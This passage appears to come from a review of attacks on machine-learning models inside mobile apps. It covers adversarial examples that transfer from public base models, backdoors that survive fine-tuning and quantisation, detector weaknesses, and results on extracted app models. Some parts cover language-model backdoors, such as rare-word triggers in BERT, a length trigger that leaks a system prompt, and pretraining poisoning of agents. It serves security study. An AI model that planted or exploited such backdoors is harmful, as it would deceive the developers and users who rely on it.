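The separately trained models matter for every experiment in this field because they show how well adversarial examples transfer without a common ancestor. Training on the same pictures as the server model was enough to give a relative fooling rate of 0.66 or more when the architecture was the same. Abdelkader and colleagues found something similar with separately trained CIFAR-10 models. Adversarial examples computed on one ResNet18 reduced the accuracy of another to about 11%, close to random guessing among 10 categories, and that of a MobileNetV2 to between 26% and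 30%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 image models, found that adversarial examples transfer better when the attacker computes them on a model trained to resist such attacks.

A successful transfer therefore doesn't prove that two models share a base model. To measure what a model inherits from its base, researchers need to compare the base model with an unrelated model trained on the same data, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and Chen did. An attacker may not have the unrelated model as an option, though, because an app developer's training pictures are often private, while the base model is free to download.

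Hong and colleagues also trained a copy of the CIFAR-10 server model for 200 more passes through the data. Examples computed on the retrained copy with the stronger method still worked almost perfectly on the original. For the weaker method, the relative fooling rate fell from 0.82 to 0.54, and the refining attack needed about 70 queries instead of 20. Long training on the same task removed little of the weakness. An app's model trained for a new task might drift further from its base.

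Comparing the two models' gradients on the same pictures predicted transfer better than the other methods the researchers tried, including comparing the models' outputs or features. If the gradients point in similar directions, a change that harms one model tends to harm the other. Gradient similarity is the similarity measure most directly tied to this risk, but an ordinary .tflite file doesn't provide the gradients needed to calculate it. The researchers also used gradient similarity to design a kind of fine-tuning that makes the phone model a less useful surrogate.

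They then tried two commercial services that produce phone models. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced a phone model functionally identical to the server version, so attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the attack barely worked. The phone model came as a TFLite file, so they could only approximate its gradients. The server accepted only whole-number pixel values, which rounded away some of the attack's small changes, and it returned only the winning category. The refining attack succeeded on 20% of pictures with the phone model's help and 23% without it. This result covers one service and one dataset, but it shows how much laboratory results can depend on gradients and detailed scores that a real attacker may not have.

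### Larger vision models

More recent experiments use *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data and meant for many tasks. Developers may attach several kinds of output to the same *g*, such as one that names an object and another that estimates its distance. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) made adversarial examples that disrupt the features as much as possible, without targeting a particular task, and measured the effect on several tasks. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) targeted the internal structure of CLIP and other vision transformers. They report that their attack worked on classification, captioning, matching pictures with text, outlining objects and estimating depth.

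These results extend the *h*(*g*(*x*)) argument beyond classifiers. A new part that writes captions can still depend on features that the attacker has disrupted.

The largest test of inheritance is *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025). It covered 352 models from 21 families of base models, with four datasets and four fine-tuning techniques, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study. The base models were trained on images without human labels. The researchers computed adversarial examples from the public feature extractor alone and compared them with other attacks, including some with full access to the target.

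The simple attack was nearly as effective as the full-access attack, regardless of the dataset, the tuning technique or the depth of the new classifier. It also did much better than a strong black-box attack that was allowed many queries, and better than nearly all attacks that used a surrogate. According to the thesis, having the base model's weights is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about the target.

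These results are more worrying than those from 2018, when a fully retrained flower model resisted most attacks. The two studies used different base models and different attacks, so it isn't clear whether newer models pass on more of their weaknesses or the attacks have improved. Vision foundation models are also usually much larger than MobileNetV2, and a phone developer may shrink one heavily before release. But the newer study tested so many models that its results are unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

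### Adversarial prompts and fine-tuned language models

Apps that contain a small language model may also be vulnerable to a shared *adversarial prompt*, which is text written or edited to make a model give an answer that its developer tried to prevent. If many apps use models derived from one base model, a prompt that works on the public base model might work on them too.

Language models might inherit more adversarial examples than image models do, because fine-tuning usually keeps their output layer, so the descendant has most of *h* as well as *g*. Fine-tuning with LoRA even leaves all the base weights unchanged. In contrast, a developer who turns an image model into a flower recogniser replaces its classifier. But language models might also inherit fewer, because an attacker has to swap whole pieces of text instead of making tiny changes, and the fine-tuning may have been meant to change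 the behaviour that the prompt exploits.

There is less direct evidence for text models than for image models. Huang and Chen describe an experiment in which Pal and Tople attacked fine-tuned models with adversarial texts, made using features that the base model had learned unintentionally. The attack had a high success rate on text prediction. Huang and Chen also expect their two-class surrogate to work on apps that classify text as positive or negative, but they tested only on images.

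Language-model experiments need the same control as image experiments. Competing models often learn from much the same public text, so an adversarial prompt could work on two of them even if neither descends from the other. To measure inheritance, researchers would have to try each prompt on a fine-tuned descendant and on an unrelated model of similar size and ability, then take the difference between the two success rates.

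## Laboratory experiments: backdoors that survive fine-tuning and conversion

Unlike an adversarial example, a backdoor requires someone to change the model beforehand so that it responds to a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. An attacker can put the backdoor in a base model on a hub, and models derived from it may then inherit the backdoor. An attacker can also put it in the copy inside a single app, where it affects only people who run that copy. Only a backdoor in a base model spreads through shared ancestry, though Huang, Zheng and colleagues list both kinds under the same heading in their survey.

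### Tampering with one app's copy

The survey describes four attacks that change a model after the developer has put it into an app. DeepPayload takes the model apart, adds a branch that detects the trigger, and puts the model back together. MalModel hides malicious content among the model's weights, which turns the app into malware. BARWM leaves the layers unchanged and uses a different invisible trigger for each picture. TYPHON rewrites a few selected weights, without training, to make the model less accurate or to give it a backdoor.

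All four attacks require the model file, which anyone who installs the app can usually extract. With it, an attacker can alter the app on their own phone, but to harm someone else they must also get the altered app or model onto that person's phone. DeepPayload, MalModel and BARWM also require control over the app's input, while TYPHON can make a model fail on ordinary inputs. The main difficulty with TYPHON is finding the few weights that matter among millions.

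These attacks don't change the model on the hub, so other apps built on the same base model are unaffected unless someone uploads the altered copy for others to build on.

### How a trigger can outlast a new classifier

An ordinary backdoor links the trigger to one of the model's own categories. This works badly in a base model, because app developers normally remove the layer that contains those categories. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem with what they called a *latent backdoor*, which links the trigger to the model's internal features instead.

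In the notation used for adversarial examples, the app's model is *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the reused part and *h* the new classifier. Suppose an attacker wants a company's face lock to mistake strangers for an employee called Anna. The attacker alters *g* so that any picture with the trigger has almost the same features as a photograph of Anna:

*g*(stranger with trigger) ≈ *g*(Anna)

The base model has no category for Anna, so testing its outputs reveals nothing about her. The company then unknowingly completes the backdoor by training *h* to recognise its staff. Because *h* learns to output "Anna" for Anna's features, it also outputs "Anna" for any stranger with the trigger.

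For this to work, the attacker needs pictures of Anna, and the company has to include her in its classifier and freeze the layers that contain the backdoor. The attacker can recommend freezing those layers in instructions published with the base model.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, using at most 50 pictures of the target. The trigger was a square covering 4% of the picture:

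| Task | Frozen layers | Trigger success | Accuracy with poisoned base | Accuracy with clean base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The researchers call the accuracy of the poisoned and clean versions comparable, but the poisoned face model was 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the clean one. A developer would probably notice the drop only by also building the app on a clean base model.

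With a single picture of the target, average attack success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The attacker can also plant backdoors for several people, hoping that one becomes important later. In a test using politicians' headshots from the internet, success stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

*BadEncoder* (2021) applied a similar idea to image encoders trained without human labels. An encoder is the *g* part of a model, and developers add their own classifier. Across six combinations of encoder and task, the trigger worked on 95.04% to 99.73% of pictures. Accuracy on normal pictures mostly stayed within one percentage point of the clean version. On a noisy collection of house numbers, accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points, so a developer comparing encoders for that task would have preferred the poisoned one. The extra training may have improved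 the features.

The attack's success depended heavily on which picture's features the trigger imitated. Three pictures of trucks gave success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. For the attack to work, the developer's classifier has to recognise the chosen picture correctly, and the attacker can't check this in advance. Using all three pictures together solved this problem and gave a success rate of 99.24%.

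### How much retraining removes a backdoor

Yao and colleagues placed a backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers in their face model and varied which layers the developer retrained. The trigger always worked when only later layers changed, but never when any earlier layer changed. Of their four defences, only retraining more layers worked without a prohibitive loss of accuracy.

The developer doesn't know which layer contains the backdoor, so the safest choice is to retrain them all. But this may not work with a small dataset, as Wang and colleagues found with their face model. The latent backdoor became much less effective when the researchers moved it to earlier layers, although they thought an attacker with more data and computing power might overcome this.

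Backdoors in text models can survive much more retraining. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune to classify text, and then retrained all its weights. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf". The table shows how often their strongest attack changed the classifier's answer to the one the attacker wanted. In the last column, the attacker had a similar public dataset but not the developer's own.

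| Task | Developer's data known | Similar data only |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: negative to positive | 100% | 100% |
| Comments: toxic to harmless | 100% | 96.7–100% |
| Email: spam to not spam | 57.8% | 60.5% |

The backdoored film-review classifier was 92.3% accurate on normal text when the attacker knew the developer's data, against 92.9% for a clean one. The spam attack was much less practical. When the attacker lacked the developer's data, it reduced the classifier's F1 score (which combines missed spam and false alarms) on ordinary email from 99.0 to 68.8 out of 100, a drop that a developer would notice.

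A language model has separate weights for each word or piece of a word, and these barely change if the word hardly appears in the developer's training text. This is why Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers. In an image model, every picture passes through the same early layers, so retraining on any pictures changes the weights that the trigger relies on. This probably explains much of the difference between their result and that of Yao and colleagues.

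The developer's retraining settings also affect how well a backdoor survives. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate and used smaller batches of examples, the attack's success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63%. The higher learning rate alone reduced it to 65.0%, while the smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. The very low learning rate that the Keras guide recommends may therefore help preserve a backdoor.

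The location of a backdoor also affects whether it survives fine-tuning in language models. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes backdoors in the later layers, so its attack puts them in the first layers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) compared the effects of planting a backdoor in different parts of a model that controls robots. After the user had fine-tuned the model, the backdoor's average success rate was 10.8% if the attacker had poisoned only the parts that fine-tuning changes most, and 42.2% if the attacker had poisoned the whole model. Poisoning only the parts that fine-tuning changes little worked best.

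Backdoors in language models vary widely in how well they survive fine-tuning. The attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) still worked every time after a model trained to classify text as positive or negative was fine-tuned to use a five-grade scale. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. The attack's success rate fell to about 40% after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base. Because the two experiments used different attacks, they don't show whether a related task preserves a backdoor better than an unrelated one.

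An attacker can also poison the text from which the base model first learns. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of this text. The trigger rarely worked in the base model, but it began to work once the next stage of training taught the model the chat format that the attack relied on. After that stage, an ordinary string used as the trigger succeeded in 92.0% of cases in a model with 4 billion weights. This rate barely changed after each of two further stages of training (91.3% and 92.7%).

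A rare string succeeded in only 10% to 14% of cases at each of the three stages. Its success rate was already low at the first stage, so this doesn't contradict Kurita and colleagues' finding that rare triggers survive retraining. All these rates allow 32 attempts per case, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The attack also worked better in larger models, which suggests that the small models used on phones may be less vulnerable.

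Some attacks use the developer's retraining to activate the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) points out that latent backdoors depend on frozen layers, and proposes an attack on image encoders that developers retrain in full. The attacker plants a backdoor and suppresses it before releasing the encoder, and fine-tuning reactivates it. Retraining every layer, the defense that worked for Yao and colleagues, could therefore trigger this kind of attack.

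### Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

Developers often quantise a model before putting it on a phone, and this step can also activate a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with Google's standard TFLite tools.

Quantisation rounds every weight, so many slightly different full-precision models turn into the same 8-bit model. If only whole numbers are permitted, for example, weights of 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11. An attacker can therefore choose a full-precision model that does not respond to the trigger but becomes backdoored after rounding.

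Small rounding errors can add up. Rounding to 8 bits moves a weight between −1 and 1 by at most about 0.004, so a score that adds up 1,280 features, each with a value of 1, could change by up to 1,280 × 0.004, or about 5. In a normal model, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so quantisation reduces accuracy only slightly. The attacker adjusts the full-precision weights so that the errors change the answer when the trigger is present.

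Ma and colleagues tested nine models, covering three architectures and three public image collections. At full precision, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer for between 0.22% and 1.04% of pictures with the trigger, about what ordinary mistakes would produce. After 8-bit quantisation, the rate rose to between 98.79% and 100%. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed within 0.7 percentage points of clean models before and after quantisation. The attack also worked with two other TFLite settings and with PyTorch Mobile, a competing toolkit.

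A check of the full-precision file on the hub would miss this backdoor, because the file behaves normally even when the input contains the trigger. A valid signature would only confirm who published the file. The developer would have to test the converted model, but many detection tools need gradients or 32-bit numbers. Each quantisation setting also produces a different model that needs its own test. The researchers reported the problem to Google's TFLite team, which confirmed that changing TFLite couldn't fix it because the cause is quantisation itself.

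The experiments assumed that the developer quantises a downloaded model without retraining it. This fits apps that use a public model unchanged. Groups that publish quantised copies of other people's models could activate the backdoor too. The assumption fits the cat-and-dog app less well, because the backdoor makes the model predict one of the base model's own categories, which the developer replaces. Ma and colleagues expect that retraining could remove the backdoor but didn't measure this. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantisation disrupted the backdoor in two models, but it worked again when the noise was somewhat stronger.

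### How well detectors work

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detection method, looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model put any picture in a given category. It repeats the search for every category, and if one needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The method can't find a latent backdoor in a base model, because the target category doesn't exist there yet. Yao and colleagues therefore ran it on a model fine-tuned from an infected base model, but the pattern it found was very different from the real trigger.

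Ma and colleagues deliberately used a trigger that should be easy to detect, but Neural Cleanse flagged only four of their nine quantised models, although all nine had active backdoors. (This count comes from their table of scores. Their text also names four models, but mostly different ones.) It flagged one of the nine full-precision versions, and identified the wrong target categories.

The researchers also tried three other detectors. STRIP checks pictures while the model is in use. It distorts each one heavily and tests whether the model's answer stays the same, as it usually does when the picture contains a trigger. STRIP worked on the quantised models but not on the full-precision ones, and the other two detectors, ABS and MNTD, failed on both. The researchers then made a trigger that works only on pictures from certain categories. It succeeded 97.50% of the time in a quantised model,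 and all four detectors missed it.

For text models, Kurita and colleagues propose testing how often each word in the vocabulary changes the classifier's answer, and treating rare words that change it unusually often as suspected triggers. The triggers stood out clearly in the film-review and toxic-comment classifiers but less so in the spam filter, and the test could miss a trigger made of several words.

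A high detection rate can still be of little use if triggers are rare. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, a detector caught 99% of inputs with a trigger but also flagged 10% of normal ones. If one input in 1,000 had a trigger, 100,000 inputs would produce 99 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

In these experiments, the researchers themselves poisoned the models, so the results can't show whether any released app contains a poisoned base model. The similarity scores in the app-store surveys can't show this either, because poisoning a base model doesn't change how closely its descendants resemble it.

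## Attacks tested on models from real apps

An attack that works on a laboratory model may fail on a model from a real app, whose developer may have used unknown training data, compressed the model or prepared images in an unusual way. Researchers have therefore extracted models from released apps and attacked them. They report success against 10 of 10 models, 38 of 53 apps and 116 of 245 models, but each figure uses a different definition of success.

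### Ten models attacked through their base

Huang and colleagues picked ten of the app models they had matched to a public one, all with MobileNetV1 or V2 as the base. For each model they found ten suitable pictures on the internet, such as ten kinds of plant for a plant identifier. They altered the pictures with 11 attack methods, using only the public base model to calculate the changes, and ran the app's model on the altered pictures. Then they repeated the attacks with a randomly chosen public model instead of the matching one. Two researchers inspected the altered pictures, and an attack counted only if people couldn't see that a picture had changed.

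The table gives the average success rate over the 11 methods. The last column is a subtraction, not a figure from the paper.

| What the app's model does | Similarity to base | Base known | Random model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies plants | 75% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Spots rotten fruit | 30% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Identifies products | 47% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Sorts into ImageNet categories | 48% | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
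| Identifies actors | 46% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Judges road conditions | 45% | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Identifies scenes | 81% | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Identifies flowers | 47% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Identifies Pokémon | 97% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Identifies skin cancers | 98% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Average | | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Knowing the base model helped attackers. Huang and colleagues note that it gave an equal or higher success rate in 99% of the 110 combinations of model and method. Counted from their results, the rate was higher in 71, equal in 38 and lower in one. In 26 of the 38 ties, the attack never fooled the model, with or without that knowledge.

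The control results for the two most similar models look oddly uniform. With the random model, the success rate was exactly 0.2 for all 11 methods on the Pokémon identifier and 0.3 for ten of them on the skin-cancer model. Very different attacks shouldn't all produce the same number. The simplest explanation is that the two models misclassified two or three of their ten pictures before anyone altered them. Huang and colleagues don't mention checking for this, although Huang and Chen later used only pictures that the target had classified correctly. If this explanation is right, the difference column measures the attack more fairly than the raw success rate.

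Success also depended heavily on the attack method. Three methods that look for the smallest possible change (Boundary, DDN and DeepFool) averaged 0.08 or 0.09, hardly more than the 0.06 they averaged with a random model. The two best methods averaged 0.40 and 0.39. This matches the laboratory finding that a change just large enough to fool one model often fails to fool a related model.

The average of 0.23 understates what attackers could do, because they can install the app, try many altered pictures on their own copy and keep the ones that work. Using the best of the 11 methods for each model raises the average to 0.50. That figure is somewhat inflated, since it takes the best of 11 results on just ten pictures.

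### Does similarity predict success?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the more an app's model resembles its base, the easier it is to attack. They report a correlation of 0.93 between similarity and attack success, where 1 would mean the ten points lie on a rising straight line.

The published data reproduce this figure. They also show how much it depends on a few models. All the correlations below except the first are arithmetic from the paper's results:

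| Models and measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All ten, success with the base known | 0.93 |
| Without the two most similar models | 0.84 |
| All ten, after subtracting the random-model rate | 0.76 |
| Both changes together | 0.60 |
| Random-model rate subtracted, ImageNet model left out | 0.93 |

The Pokémon and skin-cancer models have the highest similarity and the highest success rates, so they pull the correlation up. They also have the highest random-model rates, which may come from pictures that the models misclassify even without an attack. Subtracting those rates from the success rates removes much of their lead and leaves a difference of about 0.25, no higher than that of the scene identifier, whose similarity is 81%.

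The ImageNet model has the opposite effect. Its listed similarity is only 48%, but its difference is as large as the skin-cancer model's. The 48% may be a measurement error, because this app model looks like an unchanged copy of Google's MobileNetV1. Without this model, the correlation returns to 0.93 even after the subtraction. But a success rate of 0.26 would be surprisingly low for an unchanged copy of the base model used in the attack, because adversarial examples computed on a model normally fool that model most of the time.

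Ten models are too few to show that the link between similarity and risk is nearly linear. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.93 from ten points is compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.60 from eight points is compatible with no relationship. The models also differ in their tasks, pictures and numbers of categories. Some link is still plausible, and the theory of frozen layers predicts one.

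### Thirty-eight of 53 apps

A year later, Huang and Chen used their two-category surrogate to attack the 53 apps whose models they had matched to a public one, and they report success against 38 (71.7%). An attack succeeded if the altered pictures deceived the app without people noticing the change. They don't say what share of the pictures had to deceive the app.

The failures are weak evidence of how robust the other 15 apps are. Huang and Chen give two reasons for them. Some apps had no file listing the categories, so the researchers couldn't choose one to attack. For rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, they couldn't find enough pictures to train a good surrogate. A hospital employee with access to medical images might have enough.

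The successes are also hard to interpret. Only 26 of the 53 apps used a model for image recognition. The other 27 used models that detect objects, outline them or find the position of a body, and at least 12 of the 38 successes must come from this group. The attack makes a picture that a classifier puts in the wrong category, and Huang and Chen don't explain what counted as deceiving an app that draws an outline.

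They describe three apps in detail, each tested with 50 pictures:

| App | Layers retrained by the developer | Category attacked | Pictures misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer recognition | All | Melanoma | 47 (94%) |
| Traffic sign recognition | Only the new classifier | Stop sign | 38 (76%) |
| Banknote recognition | Top 28 and the new classifier | 500 rupees | 28 (56%) |

All three models came from MobileNetV1. The attack worked best on the model whose developer had retrained every layer, the opposite of what the correlation of 0.93 would suggest. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result agrees with Huang and Chen's laboratory tests, in which retraining more layers didn't protect the target from a surrogate.

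Huang and Chen also compare each result with the older attack, which uses only the base model. The improvements they state imply that the older attack succeeded 60% of the time on the skin app and 23% of the time on each of the other two. But 23% of 50 pictures would be 11.5 pictures, and 23% is also the average that Huang and colleagues reported for their ten models. Those two comparisons were therefore probably with that average, not with the older attack on the same app. The 60% is possible with 50 pictures, and if it comes from the same app, an attack using the base model alone was dangerous even to a fully retrained descendant.

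In the skin app, part of the harm came from the code around the model. In a screenshot of the app's response to an altered melanoma picture, the model's top answer is "not recognized", with 66% confidence, and melanoma is second with 19%. The app then told the user, "You have healthy skin." If the app had instead told users to take another picture or see a doctor when it didn't recognise one, the altered picture would have done much less damage.

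The attacker did not choose which wrong answer the app gave. To attack the 500-rupee note, Huang and Chen trained the surrogate to distinguish it from the 100-rupee note, but in their example the app read the altered note as 2,000 rupees. In the traffic sign example, the surrogate's second category was a "do not overtake" sign, but the app reported a speed limit. Such errors are enough to make an app unreliable, though a fraudster would want more control over the result.

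Huang and Chen also tested the attack on two apps that use PyTorch Mobile instead of TFLite. One recognises obstacles for visually impaired people and the other diagnoses crop diseases. They show one successful example from each, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on Google's file format, but they give no success rates.

### A stricter test on 245 models

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, used a stricter definition of success. They gathered 245 distinct models from apps on Google Play and other Android markets and tested each with 50 pictures per category. They counted a model as beaten only if a single attack method worked on at least 80% of the pictures. By this rule, only the skin app would count among the three apps that Huang and Chen describe, and only the skin-cancer model would count in the results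 of Huang and colleagues, where the two best attack methods against it each scored 0.9.

Deng and colleagues beat 116 models, or 47.35%. They contrast this with the 6.53% that existing methods could attack directly, and the contrast needs some care. The lower figure doesn't mean that the other models resisted an attack. Most of them had not yet been ready to receive one:

| What the researchers had to do first | Models | Beaten | Share |
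|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Work out how the app prepares pictures and names its categories | 156 | 80 | 51% |
| Extract a protected model from the running app | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Query a protected model inside the app | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Query a model that uses a closed framework | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Total | 245 | 116 | 47% |

The 6.53% is 16 of 245 models, but only 21 of them could be attacked without preparation. Most of the improvement came from the second row. A model may require pixel values from −1 to 1, for instance, while the attacker's software supplies values from 0 to 255. The model's output is meaningless until someone finds the right conversion in the app's code. The program AdvDroid recovers these details automatically by tracing the code that runs before and after the model.

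Even 47% may be too low. Deng and colleagues write that they attacked only image models, but 245 is also the number of distinct models of all kinds in their collection, so they may never have attacked some of the 129 that they didn't beat. On the other hand, 47% may be too high for a very cautious attacker, who would want smaller changes to the image than the study allowed, which were up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value of a pixel.

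The researchers in this study mostly computed their attacks on the app's own model, and when they could only query it, they trained a substitute from its outputs. The two Huang studies instead looked for each model's base on a hub. This difference probably explains why the Carlini and Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, succeeded against the most models here (86) but did poorly in the laboratory, where Huang and Chen computed it on a related model.

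They also measured the effect of quantisation by making quantised versions of 20 full-precision models from apps and running six attacks on both versions. At the largest change tested, attacks were 5 to 10% less successful on the quantised versions, though the Carlini and Wagner attack's success fell by only 1 to 2%. Quantisation might also explain part of the correlation that Huang and colleagues found, since three of their ten models have file names that indicate 8-bit weights. Even without any retraining, rounding can lower a model's measured similarity to a full-precision base and make the model slightly harder to fool.

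Deng and colleagues add that adversarial examples made on full-precision models transfer poorly to quantised ones, but they give no rate. Their finding applies to an attacker who downloads a full-precision MobileNet to attack an 8-bit app. Hong and colleagues tested the opposite direction and found that examples from an 8-bit copy worked almost perfectly on their server model, so the two results do not conflict.

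All these tests used Android. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a study by Hu and colleagues that got round Apple's platform by computing adversarial examples with the help of an app's Android version, then using them against the model in the iPhone version. Many companies release both versions and may put much the same model in each. The shared ancestor can then be a company's private model rather than a public one, as long as one of its two descendants is easy to extract.

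### Rebuilding the app's own model

Huang and Chen needed surrogates because a .tflite file doesn't provide gradients. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no known way to turn such a file back into a TensorFlow model. Two later projects, described by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, do something close to that.

REOM, by Zhou and colleagues, converts an on-device model into a version that supports gradient computation. The conversion goes through the Open Neural Network Exchange, a common format for moving models between libraries. Once the model is in a library that can train it, an attacker can compute adversarial examples on a copy of the target without needing a related model.

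Conversion has to undo some of the changes that made the model suitable for a phone, including rounding, which hides the effect of small changes to the input. If a layer rounds its inputs to whole numbers, inputs of 100.0 and 100.3 both become 100. The output doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to move the input. A useful copy therefore has to replace the rounding with ordinary decimal arithmetic while still giving nearly the same outputs as the phone's version.

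TIM, by Wu and colleagues, rebuilds both the model and the app code that prepares its input and interprets its output. For the model, it recovers the order of the calculations, the weights, and settings of individual operations that the phone format had dropped. It reconstructs the code as a program that runs outside the app. Recovering this code seems to matter as much as recovering the model, since Deng and colleagues couldn't attack 156 models until they had worked out the input and output steps.

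Huang, Zheng and colleagues write that such direct attacks outperform those based on similar models. This is expected in theory, because a perfect copy has the same weaknesses as the target.

### What the ancestor still adds

If an attacker can rebuild the app's own model, knowing the base model may seem unnecessary. It can still help in three situations.

Guessing the base model helps most clearly when the attacker can't extract the app's model, because a public copy of the base provides gradients without access to the file. Deng and colleagues could attack 41 models only through queries, and succeeded against 13. But the base is harder to identify when the attacker can't read the model's weights. The attacker has to compare behaviour or try the most common candidates. MobileNet would be a reasonable first guess, since 84 of the 245 models in the collection were MobileNets.

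Saving time is a weaker reason to use a related model. Deng and colleagues needed an average of 2.73 minutes to generate adversarial examples when they had full access to a model, and 62.43 minutes when they could only query it. Their program took about 26 hours to extract and attack the models in all 568 apps with on-device models. An attacker who has rebuilt a copy of the target model would therefore save little time by using a related one. If the attacker can only query the target, a suitable related model could save most of an hour and, more importantly, avoid many of the queries that a company might notice.

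The third situation is an attack on many apps at once. If one altered picture fooled every app whose model was derived from MobileNetV2, the attacker would not have to obtain each app's model. This is the threat most specific to shared base models. Neither Huang study measured it, because the researchers attacked each app separately with its own pictures.

The success rates for individual apps can't be added or multiplied to find how often one altered picture would fool several related apps. If a picture has a 23% chance of fooling each of three related apps, it fools all three about 1.2% of the time when the results are independent, but 23% of the time when the apps fail on exactly the same pictures. To measure the overlap, a study would have to give the same altered pictures to many models descended from the same base model and count how often they fail together. It would also need a control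 group of unrelated models that do the same task.

The 2022 attack is stronger than the 2021 attack but harder to reuse across apps. The 2021 attack used only the base model to calculate how to alter a picture, so an attacker could try the same picture on every descendant of that model. The 2022 attack depends on a surrogate made for one app and one category, which gives up much of that advantage. Reuse also requires a picture that is relevant to every target app. An altered photograph of a mole might be useful against five skin checkers, but an attacker would gain nothing by fooling a plant identifier with it.

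An attack on one app's model can be reused almost automatically on identical copies in other apps. Deng and colleagues found one model that filters sexual images in 19 social and video apps, and a face detector called MTCNN in 31 apps. A picture that fools the filter in one app should fool it in the other 18 if all the apps prepare pictures in the same way. Deng and colleagues describe the attack on the filter but don't report testing it across the 19 apps. An attacker wouldn't need to know which base model the filter came from, since any app's copy would do.

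### Who controls the picture

Adversarial attacks make up about a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, but Huang, Zheng and colleagues doubt that many of these attacks would work in practice. In their July 2026 survey, they call control over a model's input a strong and less practical assumption, because the user normally decides what to photograph. An attacker would have to change the user's pictures or get the user to install a modified app, and they consider both impracticable and detectable. The survey's first author, Yujin Huang, also led both Huang studies, so this criticism comes from within the field.

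The objection is strongest for the most alarming example. Someone who checks a mole takes the picture on their own phone and sees the answer a moment later. An attacker who could change the picture in between would already have control of the app or the phone, and could change the displayed answer directly. The 94% success rate shows that the model is fragile. It doesn't show a realistic way to harm a patient. (A patient who sends altered pictures to an insurer would be a different case, with the patient as the attacker.)

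For uploaded images the objection is much weaker, because the sender is the attacker and controls every pixel. Deng and colleagues give the example of a content filter on the victim's phone that checks received images. Even a sender who could switch off the filter in their own app might prefer to alter the image, since a server or the recipient's app may check it again. Deng and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite test this attack, because they altered a harmless picture of a dog until the filter classified it as sexual, while an attacker would need a sexual image to be classified as harmless. The alteration also had to be more than twice as large as their usual limit.

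Road signs are an intermediate case, because the driver points the camera but other people can reach the sign. Deng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put an altered stop sign or red light on the back of a car, so that a dash-cam app in the car behind misreads it. They attacked one such app, with about a million downloads, by training a substitute model on 50,000 queries. Eight of ten altered pictures fooled the app, but these were image files, and a printed sign would have to work at changing distances and angles, in sun and rain. Huang and Chen's 76% for stop signs has the same limitation, since they don't describe testing a printed sign either. A visible sticker may work more easily than an invisible pattern, but other drivers could see it too.

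Faces and documents have a similar gap. A person trying to pass an identity check controls both the face and the card in front of the camera. Deng and colleagues collected 23 face-recognition models and 14 models for reading identity cards, but don't report separately how many of these they attacked successfully. In one app, they pasted a patch of 20 by 20 pixels onto pictures of faces and adjusted it over 5,000 rounds, until the detector missed the face in five of the pictures. They suggest wearing such a patch in real life, but they again tested it on image files.

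An applicant who runs the identity check on their own phone could tamper with the app instead of the document. Deng and colleagues say this is harder now that many apps check themselves for modifications. Altering the document doesn't change the app, so those checks don't detect it.

A dishonest customer could profit by handing a visually impaired person a banknote altered so that their app reads it as more valuable than it is. The alteration would have to work on the paper note when the person photographs it. Huang and Chen's example did make a 500-rupee note read as 2,000 rupees, but it altered an image file and did not control which wrong value the app would announce.

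## Experiments on protected models whose base model is public

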